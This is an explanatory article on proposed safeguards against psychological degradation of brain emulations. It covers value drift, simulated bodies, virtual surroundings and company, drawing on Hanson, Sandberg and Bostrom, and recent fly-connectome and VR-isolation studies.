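# Proposed safeguards against psychological degradation of brain emulations

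## What could go wrong with an emulated mind, and what a safeguard must do

A brain emulation is a running computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to reproduce that person's thought and behaviour. Nobody has made one from a human brain, but economists, philosophers and AI researchers have argued since the 1990s about what such minds could do and what could go wrong with them. An emulation might run a thousand times faster than a person, exist in many copies at once, and live without a body or ordinary company. Nobody knows whether a human mind would stay sane under those conditions or keep its original values. The proposed safeguards include simulated bodies and surroundings, regular contact with human society, careful choice of the person to emulate, restoration from backups, scheduled resets and limits on how long a copy may live.

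### Building and running an emulation

The economist Robin Hanson (1994) gave an early description of brain emulation in *If Uploads Come First* that is still useful. Researchers would first learn how small units of the brain (synapses, cells or clusters of cells) change state in response to signals. They would then take apart one person's brain, record every unit's state and connections, and run a program that simulates all the units together. Hanson calls the result an upload and compares the job to moving software to a new computer, which programmers can do without understanding the software if they understand the language it is written in. The builders would understand the brain's units well but hardly understand the brain as a whole. This makes the project conceivable before anyone has a theory of intelligence, but it also means that the builders may have no idea why an emulation starts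 to behave oddly.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes the work in more detail. Researchers record the activity of neurons in a living brain. After death, they preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, image the slices and use software to trace each neuron from one slice to the next. Modellers choose equations for the neurons and synapses and tune them to the recordings. Finally, they connect the model to a robotic or simulated body, which turns light and sound into nerve signals and nerve signals into movement or speech.

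The same group uses "emulation" only for a model that produces the right behaviour through the same internal causes as the original, and calls a model that only matches the outputs a simulation. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It can imitate the writer's style, but if someone asks it about a childhood event missing from the diary, it will probably make up an answer. An emulation would remember the event or say that it didn't.

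The overseers of a running emulation (the people or institutions in charge of it) can speed it up, copy it, save it and restore it, none of which a doctor can do to a biological brain. Saving stores the emulation's complete state at one moment as a backup. Restoring restarts the emulation from a backup because something has gone wrong, and the emulation loses its memory of everything since that backup. Copying starts another emulation from the same state while the first keeps running. The two are identical for an instant, then diverge as their experiences differ. The scanned person, or the saved state made from the scan, is the template for every copy.

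Speed takes some arithmetic. Subjective time is time as the emulation lives it, and the speed-up, *s*, is subjective time divided by calendar time.

| Speed-up (*s*) | Subjective time in one calendar day | How long a ten-second wait feels | Calendar time needed to live 300 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 days | under 2 minutes | 30 years |
| 100 | 100 days | 17 minutes | 3 years |
| 1,000 | 2.7 years | 2.8 hours | 110 days |
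| 10,000 | 27 years | 28 hours | 11 days |

Hanson inferred that the whole world would seem sluggish to a fast upload. Computers would feel slower, and the Earth would feel bigger because every message would seem to take longer to arrive.

### Why people wanted them, and how far off they are

The safety case for emulations starts from the fact that nobody knows how to build an artificial mind with reliably decent values. A faithful emulation would inherit a person's values, which friends and colleagues have had years to judge. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a dialogue with the researcher who goes by davidad, Anders Sandberg and Lisa Thiergart, opens by suggesting that alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, would not have to become more productive if someone could run them faster. It adds that an upload of a human might come with a better guarantee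 of good values than a language model. Ten trusted researchers running at *s* = 1,000, or 1,000 times human speed, would put in 10,000 researcher-years per calendar year.

The plan only helps if emulations arrive before the AI systems they are supposed to make safe. davidad hoped for human uploads before 2040, given unlimited funding. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* came mainly from its author's concern about advanced AI, but the author has since grown less sure that emulations would help, given how fast AI is moving. Even if emulations arrive in time, a guarantee about the person who was scanned does not obviously cover whoever that person has become after a few subjective centuries of work.

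The technology is a long way from any of this. The largest complete brain map by number of neurons is of a male fruit fly, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million synaptic connections. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced it on 3 September 2026. A human brain has 86 billion neurons. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the largest piece of human brain mapped down to the synapse by 2025 was about a cubic millimetre, and people had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Recording brain activity lags behind mapping, and nobody has captured more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once. Researchers cited in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* expect a map of a mouse brain to take another 10 to 15 years. The Asimov Press author thinks it could take about five years and $100 million, and finds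 a running emulation of a human brain plausible within a few decades.

The most complete running model of a mapped brain is also a fly's. In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks, grooms itself and feeds, and said it had uploaded a fly. The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes a more limited system, with a brain model of about 140,000 simplified neurons. A small set of the model's outputs steers separately trained controllers, which move the body. Internal state, plasticity, learning and hormonal changes are largely missing. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, explains that only the wiring and the number of contacts come from the map. Every neuron gets the same threshold and time constant because nobody can measure these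 cell by cell.

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington posted results from connecting a model of a nematode worm's nervous system to a virtual fly body and training the combination to walk. The Transmitter reported the work in *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. If a worm's wiring can make a virtual fly walk, walking is poor evidence that a model has a fly's wiring. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, agreed that his company's model was "not a full blown copy of a fly".

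Much larger simulations exist, but they don't copy any particular individual's brain. A team at the Jülich Research Centre has shown that the JUPITER supercomputer can run a network with the 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections of the human cortex, according to Tangermann's *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* describes a model of the mouse cortex with nearly ten million neurons, which draws on general databases of cell types and connections. Computing power is becoming less of an obstacle, but nobody has the data to simulate one individual's brain at this scale.

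### Four kinds of failure

Degradation means a loss of sanity, competence or stable character in an emulation that started out normal. At least four different things could be happening when an emulation seems to "go mad" or its values change, and a cure for one may do nothing for another.

**Acute breakdown** comes from poor input or isolation. Hanson thought that an upload with no connection to the world would probably go crazy or attempt suicide, but that quite crude fingers and eyes or ears might be enough to make its life worth living. Speed makes this failure more dangerous, because at *s* = 1,000 an emulation would experience a ten-minute fault in its link to the outside as about a week of isolation, which could be over before an engineer had located the problem.

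**Value drift** is a change in what an emulation cares about, whether or not it is otherwise healthy. Someone who spends thirty years abroad may come home with different loyalties without being ill. Similarly, a drifted copy could pass every test of memory and reasoning. Hanson described a related process in populations of emulations. Those that want more copies of themselves, and can pay for them, multiply. This shifts the typical emulation's values even if no single copy's values change, so overseers who examined copies one at a time would miss it.

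**Growing inflexibility** would come from the amount of experience itself. Hanson suggested that after a few hundred or a thousand subjective years, uploads might go crazy in some unknown way or become less and less able to learn. He based this on a loose comparison with software that reaches its capacity limits and gave no mechanism, so the figure is a guess. If he is right, better surroundings might not help. A copy running at *s* = 1,000 would reach 300 years within four months of starting work.

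**Faults in the emulation itself** can look like mental illness. Hanson expected "proto-uploads" to go crazy or attempt suicide. These are models that are nearly good enough but get something wrong, such as the hormonal regulation of emotions. An emulation that seems depressed to a psychiatrist might have a wrong constant in its model of a receptor.

How likely such faults are depends on how much biology a model can safely leave out. The usual argument for leaving out a lot, which davidad sets out in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, is that thought is fast and chemical diffusion is slow, so the processing must happen in cell membranes and at synapses. But he put the chance that membrane proteins would prove a blocker for the project at about 70 per cent, and the chance for glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, at about 30. The argument is also weaker for slow processes such as mood,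 sleep and long-term learning, which unfold over hours, days or years and so give slow chemistry time to act. An emulation might therefore hold a sensible conversation but deteriorate over a subjective month. There are few data that could reveal this in advance, since whole-brain recordings in animals last minutes to hours. Another worry in the dialogue is that modellers could keep adjusting parameters until a bad model fits its data very well. Scientists also have no consensus on what "good enough" means, according to Jeffrey Brown, a doctoral student quoted by the McGovern Institute.

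These failures would be hard to tell apart, because any of them might make a copy withdrawn and repetitive. Overseers could restart the same saved state in better surroundings. If the copy stayed well, isolation probably caused the original breakdown. If it failed at the same subjective age wherever they put it, they would suspect accumulated experience or a fault in the model, and a fault in the model would also be present in every backup. Nobody has been able to try this method, and it is ethically troubling because it may put a mind through the same breakdown twice.

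### Four questions for a safeguard

An assessment of any proposed safeguard should start with which of these failures it addresses. A richer simulated world, for example, might prevent acute breakdown without correcting a badly modelled hormone.

Another question is whether a safeguard prevents the failure or only repairs it. Repair depends on somebody noticing the failure, and value drift may show no visible signs. Repair also comes late, since overseers can return a copy to last week's state but cannot take back the advice it gave or the code it wrote in the meantime.

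Safeguards differ in how much they slow an emulation and how much human labour they need. A researcher is run at *s* = 1,000 to produce more output, and a safeguard that lowers the average speed to 20 loses most of that output. Human attention is also scarce. At *s* = 1,000, a single copy lives about 19 subjective years in one calendar week, and somebody working at ordinary speed has to review them.

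Finally, a safeguard that keeps a copy healthy by interrupting or erasing its life may weaken the reasons for trusting it. Those reasons depend on the emulation being recognisably the person others knew, with that person's memories and commitments.

### What counts as evidence

With no human emulation to study, every claim about these safeguards rests on argument, on calculation, or on analogy with biological humans and animals.

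Most of Hanson's claims about madness are sensible arguments, but he had no case to check them against, and an equally sensible person could hold that uploads would adapt to almost anything. Calculations are more reliable within their limits. The waiting times in the table above are exact, but they don't show what a three-hour wait between sentences does to a mind. If a calculation starts from a guess, such as a safe lifespan of 300 years, its result is also a guess.

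Arguments by analogy draw on observations of prisoners in solitary confinement, crews at remote stations, animals raised alone and people in old age. All of them had bodies, and none had minds running faster than normal. Old age is an especially poor guide because a ninety-year-old has both long experience and an ageing brain, while an emulation could have the experience without the ageing. Animal studies can show how isolation affects behaviour, but very little about how it affects commitments or ideals. The fly model does not help yet because it largely lacks the learning and hormones that would have to go wrong. Human lifespans reach only about 120 years, well short of the ages at which Hanson expected trouble.

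## How much of a body an emulated mind needs

In a living person, nerves carry signals to the brain from the eyes, skin, muscles and organs, and blood supplies it with oxygen, sugar and hormones. The brain's signals move the body, which changes what the senses pick up next. A brain scan captures none of this, so the builders of an emulation have to supply substitutes. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) proposed a system of three programs that simulate the brain, the body and the surroundings. The body program turns motor signals into movement and the state of the body into sensory signals. A robot, or even a biological body with nerve interfaces, could replace the simulated body.

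They also distinguish an adequate body from a convincing one. An adequate body gives the emulation enough of the right kind of information to function and act. A convincing body feels almost exactly like the one the person had before. Disagreements about bodies for emulations are mostly about how convincing the body would have to be for the emulation to be sane and trustworthy.

### What passes between brain and body

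Sandberg and Bostrom think an emulation could do without some of its original senses for a short test run. They expect trouble over longer periods because sensory or motor deprivation appears to cause intellectual and perceptual deficits within a few days, a finding they cite from a 1966 study by Zubek and Macneill. An emulation running at *s* = 1,000 would go through three subjective days in a little over four minutes.

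Of the senses, vision takes the most computing, although the program only has to produce what the retina would register, sharp in the centre and coarse at the edges. Realistic touch may need new forces on the skin about a thousand times a second. Smell changes slowly but involves some 350 kinds of receptor, and in 2008 nobody had simulated it for virtual reality. Balance takes almost no computing, since it depends only on gravity and the movement of fluid in the inner ear.

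A missing sense is probably less dangerous than a wrong one. Blind and deaf people stay sane, while a mismatch between the eyes and the inner ear makes healthy passengers seasick. An emulation with a badly timed balance signal might feel sick for as long as it ran.

Movement depends on a fast loop in which the brain sends out motor signals, the body model calculates how the muscles and joints respond, and simulated stretch sensors signal the limbs' new positions. Circuits in the spinal cord also learn some of the skill involved, and a scan of the head alone would lose them. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that a standard model of a spinal cord might adapt to the new brain over subjective months, roughly as patients recover in rehabilitation. The simulated body would be essentially paralysed in the meantime. At *s* = 1,000, the emulation would live through three months of this in about two hours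 of the overseers' time. Scanning the cord as well seems better, because it has only about 13.5 million neurons, roughly a ten-thousandth of the brain's number, and would add very little to the work of scanning or running the emulation.

The body model also has to generate the signals for interoception, the sense by which people feel their heartbeat, their breathing and a full stomach. Fairly simple medical models already reproduce blood oxygen accurately, and Sandberg and Bostrom think this might be enough to link exertion with the state of the brain. Errors in these signals could be very unpleasant. For example, rising carbon dioxide in the blood makes people feel that they are suffocating, so a body model stuck at a high reading could keep an emulation in a panic while its virtual body looked healthy. Omitting the signals might be safer, but it might also flatten the emulation's emotions,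 since a racing heart and a tight stomach are part of how people experience fear. These possibilities are inferred from ordinary physiology, and we don't know which would happen.

Hormones and nutrients reach the brain through the blood and can act over minutes to months. A model has to make them rise and fall plausibly with meals, effort, threat and sleep. Sandberg and Bostrom think simple models would do if the aim is a realistic response to hunger and eating, but that is an undemanding standard. Patients with too little thyroid hormone often become slow and depressed, and high doses of steroid drugs can bring on mania, so a small error in a hormone model could change an emulation's temperament. Unlike doctors, the overseers could read every simulated hormone level directly and correct it, but this wouldn't help if the brain model responded wrongly to a correct level.

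Finally, a good scan would include the body's main daily clock, which is in the brain, but that clock needs light to stay in step with the day. The light has to follow subjective time. At *s* = 1,000 a subjective day lasts 86 seconds, and an emulation watching a real six-hour afternoon through a camera would wait about eight subjective months for the evening. Without a light cycle the clock would probably drift, as it does in many totally blind people, and sleep would drift with it. Overseers might want to abolish sleep because it takes up about a third of the time they are paying for, but a brain model faithful enough to think like a person would presumably get tired like one too, and nobody knows which parts of sleep an emulation could safely skip.

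### What a body costs to run

Computing power is not a good reason to give an emulation a poor body. Sandberg and Bostrom started from a simulation of 30 upper-limb muscles, which took 240 seconds per frame on a single processor doing a few billion operations a second. They scaled this up twentyfold to cover the body's roughly 600 muscles and estimated that it would need about a hundred trillion (10¹⁴) operations a second. Their figure may be a little low, because running the full body at 25 frames a second would take 120,000 of those processors, or several hundred trillion operations a second. A cruder body would need far less computing power, and a model with 200 rigid bones and over 300 directions of movement already ran on an ordinary workstation in 2008.

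| What the computer runs | Operations per second at human speed | Cost of the body compared with this |
|---|---|---|
| Body with about 600 soft muscles | 10¹⁴ | – |
| Surroundings convincing to every sense | several times 10¹⁴ | – |
| Brain with simple spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ | 1 part in 10,000 |
| Brain with detailed electrical behaviour | 10²² | 1 part in 100 million |
| Brain with the chemistry of metabolism as well | 10²⁵ | 1 part in 100 billion |

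These are all rough estimates from 2008, and nobody knows which brain row applies. Zanichelli and colleagues give a lower figure for simple models, between 0.3 million and 4 million operations a second for each mouse neuron. If human neurons needed the same, 86 billion of them would need between 3 × 10¹⁶ and 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. Even then, the body would need only 0.03 to 0.4 per cent as much computation as the brain. Knowing what to put in the model, especially in its chemistry, is a much bigger problem than running it.

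Running an emulation faster makes the engineering harder but doesn't change the ratio of body to brain computation much. A simulated body has to run as fast as the brain, so at *s* = 1,000 both need a thousand times more computing power. A robot body couldn't keep up, because a reach that took its arm one second would feel like 17 minutes. Sandberg and Bostrom calculate that the fastest nerve fibres carry a signal across the brain in about a millisecond, and that light covers 300 kilometres in that time. At *s* = 1,000 the signal would have only a microsecond, in which light covers 300 metres, so the computers running the brain and the body would have to be close together.

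### A generic body or the original one

Zanichelli and colleagues describe a dispute over whether an emulation could live in any working body or would need a copy of its original one. There are two arguments for a copy. First, people tune their skills to the length and weight of their limbs and the properties of their muscles, through changes in both the brain and the spinal cord. Second, hormones and other chemicals constantly affect mood, drives and temperament, so a different internal chemistry might produce a somewhat different person.

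Zanichelli and colleagues cite the 2008 roadmap for much of this case, but Sandberg and Bostrom are less demanding in its chapter on bodies. They write that early emulations need only an adequate body, and that a newly started emulation may need time and effort to learn to use it.

Zanichelli and colleagues take the argument for a generic body largely from a 2022 piece by McKenzie. The argument is that long-term memories and personality are presumably stored in the brain's structure, while the rest of the body mostly causes temporary changes such as shifts in mood. People who lose limbs or organs, or receive an artificial cochlea or retina, remain the same people. The brain also keeps orderly maps of the body's surface and muscles, which engineers could use to connect substitute signals. If the emulation can still learn, it should be able to adapt to any remaining differences.

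The evidence on skills favours the generic body. Shadmehr and Mussa-Ivaldi (1994) ran the main experiment behind the claim that people tune their movements to their own limbs, and it also shows how readily people retune them. Volunteers reached for targets while holding the handle of a robot arm that pushed their hands off course. Their movements were bent at first and straightened with practice. When the robot stopped pushing, their movements bent the other way for a while. Rare patients who have lost both touch and the sense of limb position below the neck provide a harder test. Some have learned to walk again by watching their legs, though it takes constant attention and they may fall if the lights go out. Sandberg and Bostrom also point out that people with spinal injuries do not lose their personal identity.

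But all these people kept their own hormones and the feeling in their faces. Even a patient with a severed spinal cord has the vagus nerve, which connects many organs to the brainstem without passing through the cord. So the human cases are fairly good evidence that an emulation could cope with unfamiliar limbs, but poor evidence about unfamiliar chemistry.

McKenzie's distinction between lasting identity and passing states is also weaker for an emulation than for a patient. A week of altered hormones is a passing state. But if a copy spent thirty subjective years slightly more anxious or less affectionate than its template, the mood would influence which friendships it kept and which risks it took, and its brain would store the results as memories and habits. The body model would then have caused value drift. This is only an argument, but it is a reason to spend money on simulating body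 chemistry accurately before muscles.

Adapting to a generic body also has a drawback, because it changes the brain. Relearning how to hold a cup is probably harmless. Overseers could let one copy adjust, check that it was still recognisably the same person, and start later copies from its saved state, but they would then be relying heavily on that one check.

### What embodied flies and worms have shown

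Researchers can test parts of this now by emulating insects. Collins (2018), in *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"*, proposed detailed emulations of insect nervous systems with only approximate models of the rest of the animal, and thought this could be possible within 20 years. Two preprints from late 2026 come close to trying it, although they use much simpler model neurons than Collins had in mind.

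Muñoz Arias (2026), in *The cyborg fly*, simulated the bodies of two flies, one female and one male, and ran each with the complete wiring of a fly's brain and nerve cord (the insect's counterpart of a spinal cord). The experiment kept the wiring fixed and replaced the muscles with other devices, including springs and geared electric motors. When something pushes a fly's leg joint, the leg's motor neurons resist. This reflex survived in 39 of 40 set-ups. It failed when one joint of every leg had a motor and the others had muscles. Motors on every joint worked, so the likely cause was a mismatch between neighbouring joints. If that is true of larger animals, a consistently foreign body might be easier to live in than one that mixes faithful and crude parts.

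The reflex was much less tolerant of errors in the senses. Reversing the tuning of the leg's position sensors reversed the reflex. The reflex also disappeared when the sensors' maximum firing rate was 100 signals a second instead of 200, and 200 was itself a guess. In another run, a fly with electric motors seemed to drift sideways as it walked because the simulation calculated the physics in steps that were too coarse. Someone observing a similar fault in an emulated person could easily mistake it for a neurological symptom.

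More complex behaviour did not appear. The network never held the fly's body upright or coordinated its six legs, and in free flight the body tipped past 45 degrees within 28 to 245 milliseconds. Muñoz Arias had to add engineered controllers, which the network could command but not replace. The brain model may be at fault, because the number of synapses between two neurons is an imperfect measure of how strongly one affects the other, and the model leaves out learning, chemical modulation and most of the direct electrical links between neurons. The simulated body may also be wrong, since in flight it lost half its rotation in about half a wingbeat, while a real fly takes about two wingbeats. Researchers can't use present models to tell whether the fault is in the brain or the body, and a team with a clumsy human emulation would have the same problem.

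A month earlier, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) had reported in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* that an untrained network of 172,433 neurons guided a simulated fly around obstacles to sources of odour. Twenty simulated flies each walked through nine arenas containing 32 sources in all, and reached 30.25 of them on average. With the wiring shuffled, the average fell to 5.8. When the researchers switched off the senses and replayed the same leg commands, the flies reached only 2 per cent of the sources. They concluded that navigation needs both the real wiring and sensory feedback.

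Muñoz Arias rebuilt their system and disagreed about the wiring. The rebuild was imperfect, reaching an average of 22.8 sources, but shuffling the wiring hurt its performance in the same way. The system included a hand-written rule that slowed the legs on the side where the odour was stronger, and the network affected navigation only through one number, a measure of how attractive the odour was. Without the rule, the fly did no better than a random walk. With the number fixed at +1, shuffled wiring did about as well as real wiring, reaching 22.9 sources against 23.5. The result about feedback still stands, but it shows little more than that the fly has to smell an odour to follow it.

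Other embodied animal models have the same ambiguity. Some groups build the fly's wiring into a movement controller, as in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026). When such a controller is also trained to move the body, as in one that Minnick and colleagues describe, the training may contribute as much to good walking as the wiring does. Zanichelli and colleagues report worm models that reproduce basic behaviours in a simulated body, and models of young zebrafish that respond to a moving scene as real fish do. The review *The embodied brain* (2026) stresses that brain and body models depend on each other, and notes that simulation allows experiments that would be unethical on an animal, such as cutting its spinal cord.

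The case for a generic body depends most on the assumption that an emulated brain would adapt to a body it had never had. None of these experiments tests that assumption. Muñoz Arias's flies could not learn at all. By weakening one set of synapses, Minnick and colleagues got their fly to avoid an odour it had previously approached, but learning to avoid a smell is very different from learning to use new legs.

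### The objection that no simulated body would do

An article in Gizmodo that draws on Sandberg's work accepts that a brain needs a body and asks what engineers would have to re-create. Some philosophers go further and would reject even a perfect simulated body. Their view comes from embodied cognition, a tradition that treats thinking as something a whole organism does in its surroundings. A living body has to eat, breathe and repair itself or it dies, and on this view hunger, fear and caring about anything arise from that situation. A simulated body, they argue, only has a number labelled "hunger", and the computer would run just as well if the number were zero. John Searle made a similar point about computer models of the mind, noting that a simulated rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet.

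Functionalists reply that a mental state is defined by what causes it and what it causes. The brain is connected to the stomach only through nerves and blood. If a body model delivers the same signals at the same moments, each emulated neuron does what the original would have done, and the emulation looks for food and gets irritable when lunch is late. On this view, thinking is more like arithmetic than rain, because a computer that simulates adding two numbers really adds them. Sandberg and Bostrom base the possibility of emulation on a related assumption, that a computer could in principle compute the brain's activity. They add that this doesn't show the computation is feasible.

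Part of the objection is an engineering claim that the body performs some of the functions people credit to the brain. The spinal cord shows that this is partly true, and a fuller model can account for it. Whether a simulated creature feels anything is a separate question that no test of behaviour would settle. The functionalist can defend a simulated body as a safeguard against breakdown without settling it, because the defence requires only that the same signals produce the same brain activity and therefore the same behaviour. If the critics are right about feeling, an emulation could be stable and competent without minding what happened to it, which would matter a great deal for how people ought to treat it.

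### From stable function to fidelity of character

The list below runs from what an emulation probably needs to keep functioning to what it might need to remain the same person, though the order is partly a guess.

1. Some working senses and some way to act, with no long gaps in subjective time. Studies of deprived humans support the need for this. Hanson's suggestion that crude eyes and fingers might be enough is a guess.
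2. A generic body with accurate and well-timed feedback from its limbs and sense of balance. Human patients and the fly reflex give some support, but nobody has replaced a person's whole body at once.
3. Steady signals from the organs, above all breathing and blood gases. Human physiology shows that wrong signals can cause distress. How much detail the model needs is a guess.
4. A day and night in subjective time, with sleep. The evidence from biological humans is good. Whether a modified emulation could do without sleep is a guess.
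5. The template's own spinal cord and approximate proportions. These would probably save a surgeon or a pianist a long period of retraining, and matter less to someone whose work is reading and talking.
6. The template's own hormone levels, and the way they respond to stress, food and age. Clinical cases show that hormones affect temperament. That small errors would add up to different values over subjective decades is a guess, though a worrying one for anybody planning to run a copy that long.
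7. A full copy of the original body, down to the gut and immune system. That character depends on this much detail is a guess, with little evidence either way.

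## Virtual surroundings and company

An emulation needs surroundings and something to do in them, as well as a body. Sandberg and Bostrom, in their Future of Humanity Institute roadmap, judge surroundings, like bodies, by whether they are adequate and whether they are convincing. In 2008 they thought game engines and online worlds such as Second Life were probably already adequate for testing. Convincing surroundings, which an emulation could hardly tell from reality, might matter only for the long-term mental well-being of emulated people, who would probably find a merely adequate world confining or unstimulating.

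The proposed safeguard is a rich virtual world meant to keep emulations from breaking down. "Rich" can mean varied things to see and hear, worthwhile activity, rest, privacy, or other minds to talk to. These features address different causes of trouble, and providing other minds requires far more resources than the others.

### What a virtual world has to supply

Varied sensory input addresses deprivation and monotony. Rozanov, Ryumin and colleagues (2022), in *Applications of methods of psychological support developed for astronauts*, describe restoring the usual sensory input as the main principle of psychological support in spaceflight. The simulated details needn't be perfect. According to work that Sandberg and Bostrom cite, people accept a 3 per cent change in the length of an object they are attending to and a 20 per cent change in one they aren't. Keeping the world varied is harder,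 because at *s* = 1,000 all the new books, music and places that people create in a calendar day have to last the emulation 2.7 subjective years. Software or other emulations would therefore have to produce most of the novelty.

Familiar surroundings might also reduce value drift. *Prospects for Psychological Support in Interplanetary Expeditions* recommends virtual reality partly to counter homesickness and the loss of memories of ordinary life on Earth. An emulation that still shops, cooks and takes the bus might keep more of its old outlook than one that lives in a palace, but nobody has tested this idea on astronauts or any other people.

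Boredom needs a different remedy, because comfort doesn't cure it. *Protective Isolation for Patients with Haematological Malignancies* followed 18 patients confined to hospital rooms in Italy. Television and Wi-Fi were important to them, but most were still bored and anxious, and they wanted to be with other people. *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016), a book-length forecast of an economy run by emulations, describes leisure in virtual worlds of spectacular comfort and beauty. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* imagines penthouses, feasts and Ferraris created from nothing. Emulations may soon tire of such luxuries if they get them without effort and enjoy them alone. Work is a more promising remedy, since a proof or a piece of software has consequences outside the simulation.

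Slate Star Codex quotes Hanson's figures for biological workers, who lose about 0.1 per cent of their mental performance per minute of work and recover about 1 per cent per minute of rest, so an hour's work would need a break of about six minutes. Such breaks address tiredness within a day but not exhaustion over decades.

An emulation can also rest faster than it works, as Hanson expects most to do. Twelve subjective hours off take 43 calendar seconds at *s* = 1,000 and about five at *s* = 8,000. Both speeds require the same total computation, because running twice as fast uses twice the computing power for half as long. Overseers would therefore have little reason to cut rest to save time, but those short of computing power would still have a reason to cut it.

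Privacy addresses the stress of crowding. The psychologist Irwin Altman used the word to mean the amount of personal space people need to feel comfortable. His chamber studies were the starting point for *Effects of isolation, crowding, and different psychological countermeasures on crew behavior* (Shved, Kuznetsova and colleagues, 2022). In a virtual world everybody can easily have a house with a lock on the door. The lock keeps out companions, but overseers can still read the emulation's whole state, and they have good reason to, since they are looking for early signs of degradation. An emulation might find permanent observation by strangers harder to bear than a crowded cabin.

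Finally, company helps with loneliness, and friends also notice when someone has become obsessive or cruel, and sometimes tell them. An emulation alone in a beautiful landscape would have no one to do this, so it could stay cheerful while its values changed.

### Why scenery is cheap and company is dear

Simulating convincing surroundings for an emulation running at human speed takes only several hundred trillion operations a second. For photorealistic vision, Sandberg and Bostrom cite an estimate of 518 to 1,037 trillion at 30 frames a second, which they think may be too high. Simulating all the sound in a room two metres each way takes up to 16 trillion, and other methods need less computation.

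A companion who is a real person requires emulating a whole brain. With simple spiking neurons, that takes 10¹⁸ operations a second, as much computing as two or three thousand private worlds. If the emulation must include detailed electrical behaviour, one companion takes as much computing as about 25 million worlds. Even at the lowest brain estimate in the previous section, 3 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, a companion takes about 75 times as much computing as a world.

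In Hanson's scenario, emulations spend their leisure in splendid surroundings but work in plainer virtual offices that won't distract them. Intelligent characters who exist only to populate the scenery are usually too expensive.

The companion also has to run at the same speed. Slate Star Codex illustrates this with a couple who separate when he takes a job at 10,000 times human speed and her employer will pay for only 100. Every minute she spoke would take him 100 minutes to hear. He eventually pays for a fast copy of her for company when he is lonely. The companions' computers must also be close together. By Hanson's calculation, emulations at *s* = 1,000 can meet comfortably in virtual reality only if their computers are within about 15 kilometres of each other. Light takes a tenth of a millisecond to travel that far and back, which feels like a tenth of a second at this speed.

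Giving an emulation a full-time friend with no other job doubles the running cost. Colleagues add no cost if the overseers wanted their work anyway. In the large labour markets that Hanson describes, teams start together, retire or end together, almost never break up and mostly socialise among themselves. Ten alignment researchers running at *s* = 1,000 could likewise share a virtual building instead of working in ten separate ones. This seems the obvious way to provide company, though each researcher's social circle would be nine people who all do the same job.

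### Trials of virtual reality in confinement

Researchers have tried virtual reality on biological people in confinement, but the trials are small and short. In *The scent of serenity*, Abbott, Russell and colleagues (2026) ran a two-week trial with 29 sailors on a US Navy warship, 23 of whom finished. Of those 23, ten were controls, five used an ordinary headset and eight used a headset with a machine that released matching smells. The headset users had four 15-minute sessions in a virtual garden, forest or beach with no people or animals.

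After sessions with scent, average negative mood was 13.9 on a scale from 10 to 50, down from 16.4 at the start of the trial. The effect size (*d* = −1.3) is conventionally large because the eight sailors changed by similar amounts, but a drop of 2.5 points is modest. The control group had no comparable measurement, so 15 minutes off duty might have helped as much. Over the two weeks, the three groups did not differ in how their mood or stress changed.

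Another experiment makes the time-off explanation more plausible. *Effects of exposure to immersive computer-generated virtual nature and control environments* compared mood after virtual nature with mood after another virtual scene, rather than with mood beforehand. Positive feelings benefited more from nature, but negative feelings were almost identical, at 1.17 after nature and 1.20 after the control scene. *Brief virtual nature exposure and acute stress* reports inconclusive results and suggests that flat images of nature may be too weak.

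Shved and colleagues kept six people in a 50-cubic-metre chamber for 14 days, with no control group. Each had four sessions in a virtual private room, where they could change the furnishings, the weather outside the window and the light in the fireplace. The more introverted people were, the more support they got from the virtual room, while extraverts got more from talking to the duty crew outside. The correlations were about 0.9, but they are weak evidence because the study had only six people and many questionnaires. Five of the six slept less during the isolation.

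Face-reading software registered more happiness and less anger after the virtual sessions, but also more disgust. Shved and colleagues link the disgust to an earlier experiment in which some people's bad mood returned as soon as they left the virtual world. An emulation would not have this problem because it could not leave its virtual world for the real one, but this also means it could not escape to the real world if the virtual one was bad.

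The remaining evidence is thinner still:

- *Virtual Reality “exergames”* had five men exercise for two weeks with a virtual river and two weeks without it, a month apart. Motivation and mood were better with the river, or tended to be, and there was little physiological difference.
- Groenveld, Boekelder and colleagues (2026), in *Patients’ experiences with using virtual reality for comfort during source isolation*, gave headsets to hospital patients in isolation for up to five days. They interviewed the patients afterwards, which cannot produce an effect size.
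- Antarctic research, as Shved and colleagues summarise it, mostly describes isolation without testing a virtual remedy. People who winter there show physical signs of stress and sleep differently, but usually report little change in their well-being. Researchers also have trouble separating the effects of isolation from those of cold and thin air.

Larger trials exist outside confinement. *Virtual Reality and Stress Management*, a systematic review, includes one in which 77 people with an anxiety disorder cycled through either virtual nature or virtual abstract paintings, and the nature group reported more stress relief. *Human behavior and performance in deep space exploration* lists many psychological measures that space crews already use, but concludes that they need further research before they can be called evidence-based.

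At best, these trials show that pleasant scenery can lift a confined person's mood for a few minutes. Their participants had real colleagues, ate real food and knew they would soon go home. An emulation might spend decades in its virtual world, and the trials don't show whether a virtual forest that helps for fifteen minutes would still help after ten years.

### Copies, other people and AI characters

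Copies of oneself are the easiest companions to obtain, because they need no new scan. Hanson expects all the copies of one person to form a clan whose members trust each other more than relatives or identical twins do today. But two fresh copies share the same memories and mistaken opinions, so they have nothing new to tell each other and neither is likely to correct the other. Hanson also thinks that having only one member of a clan in each social setting would avoid complicated relationships.

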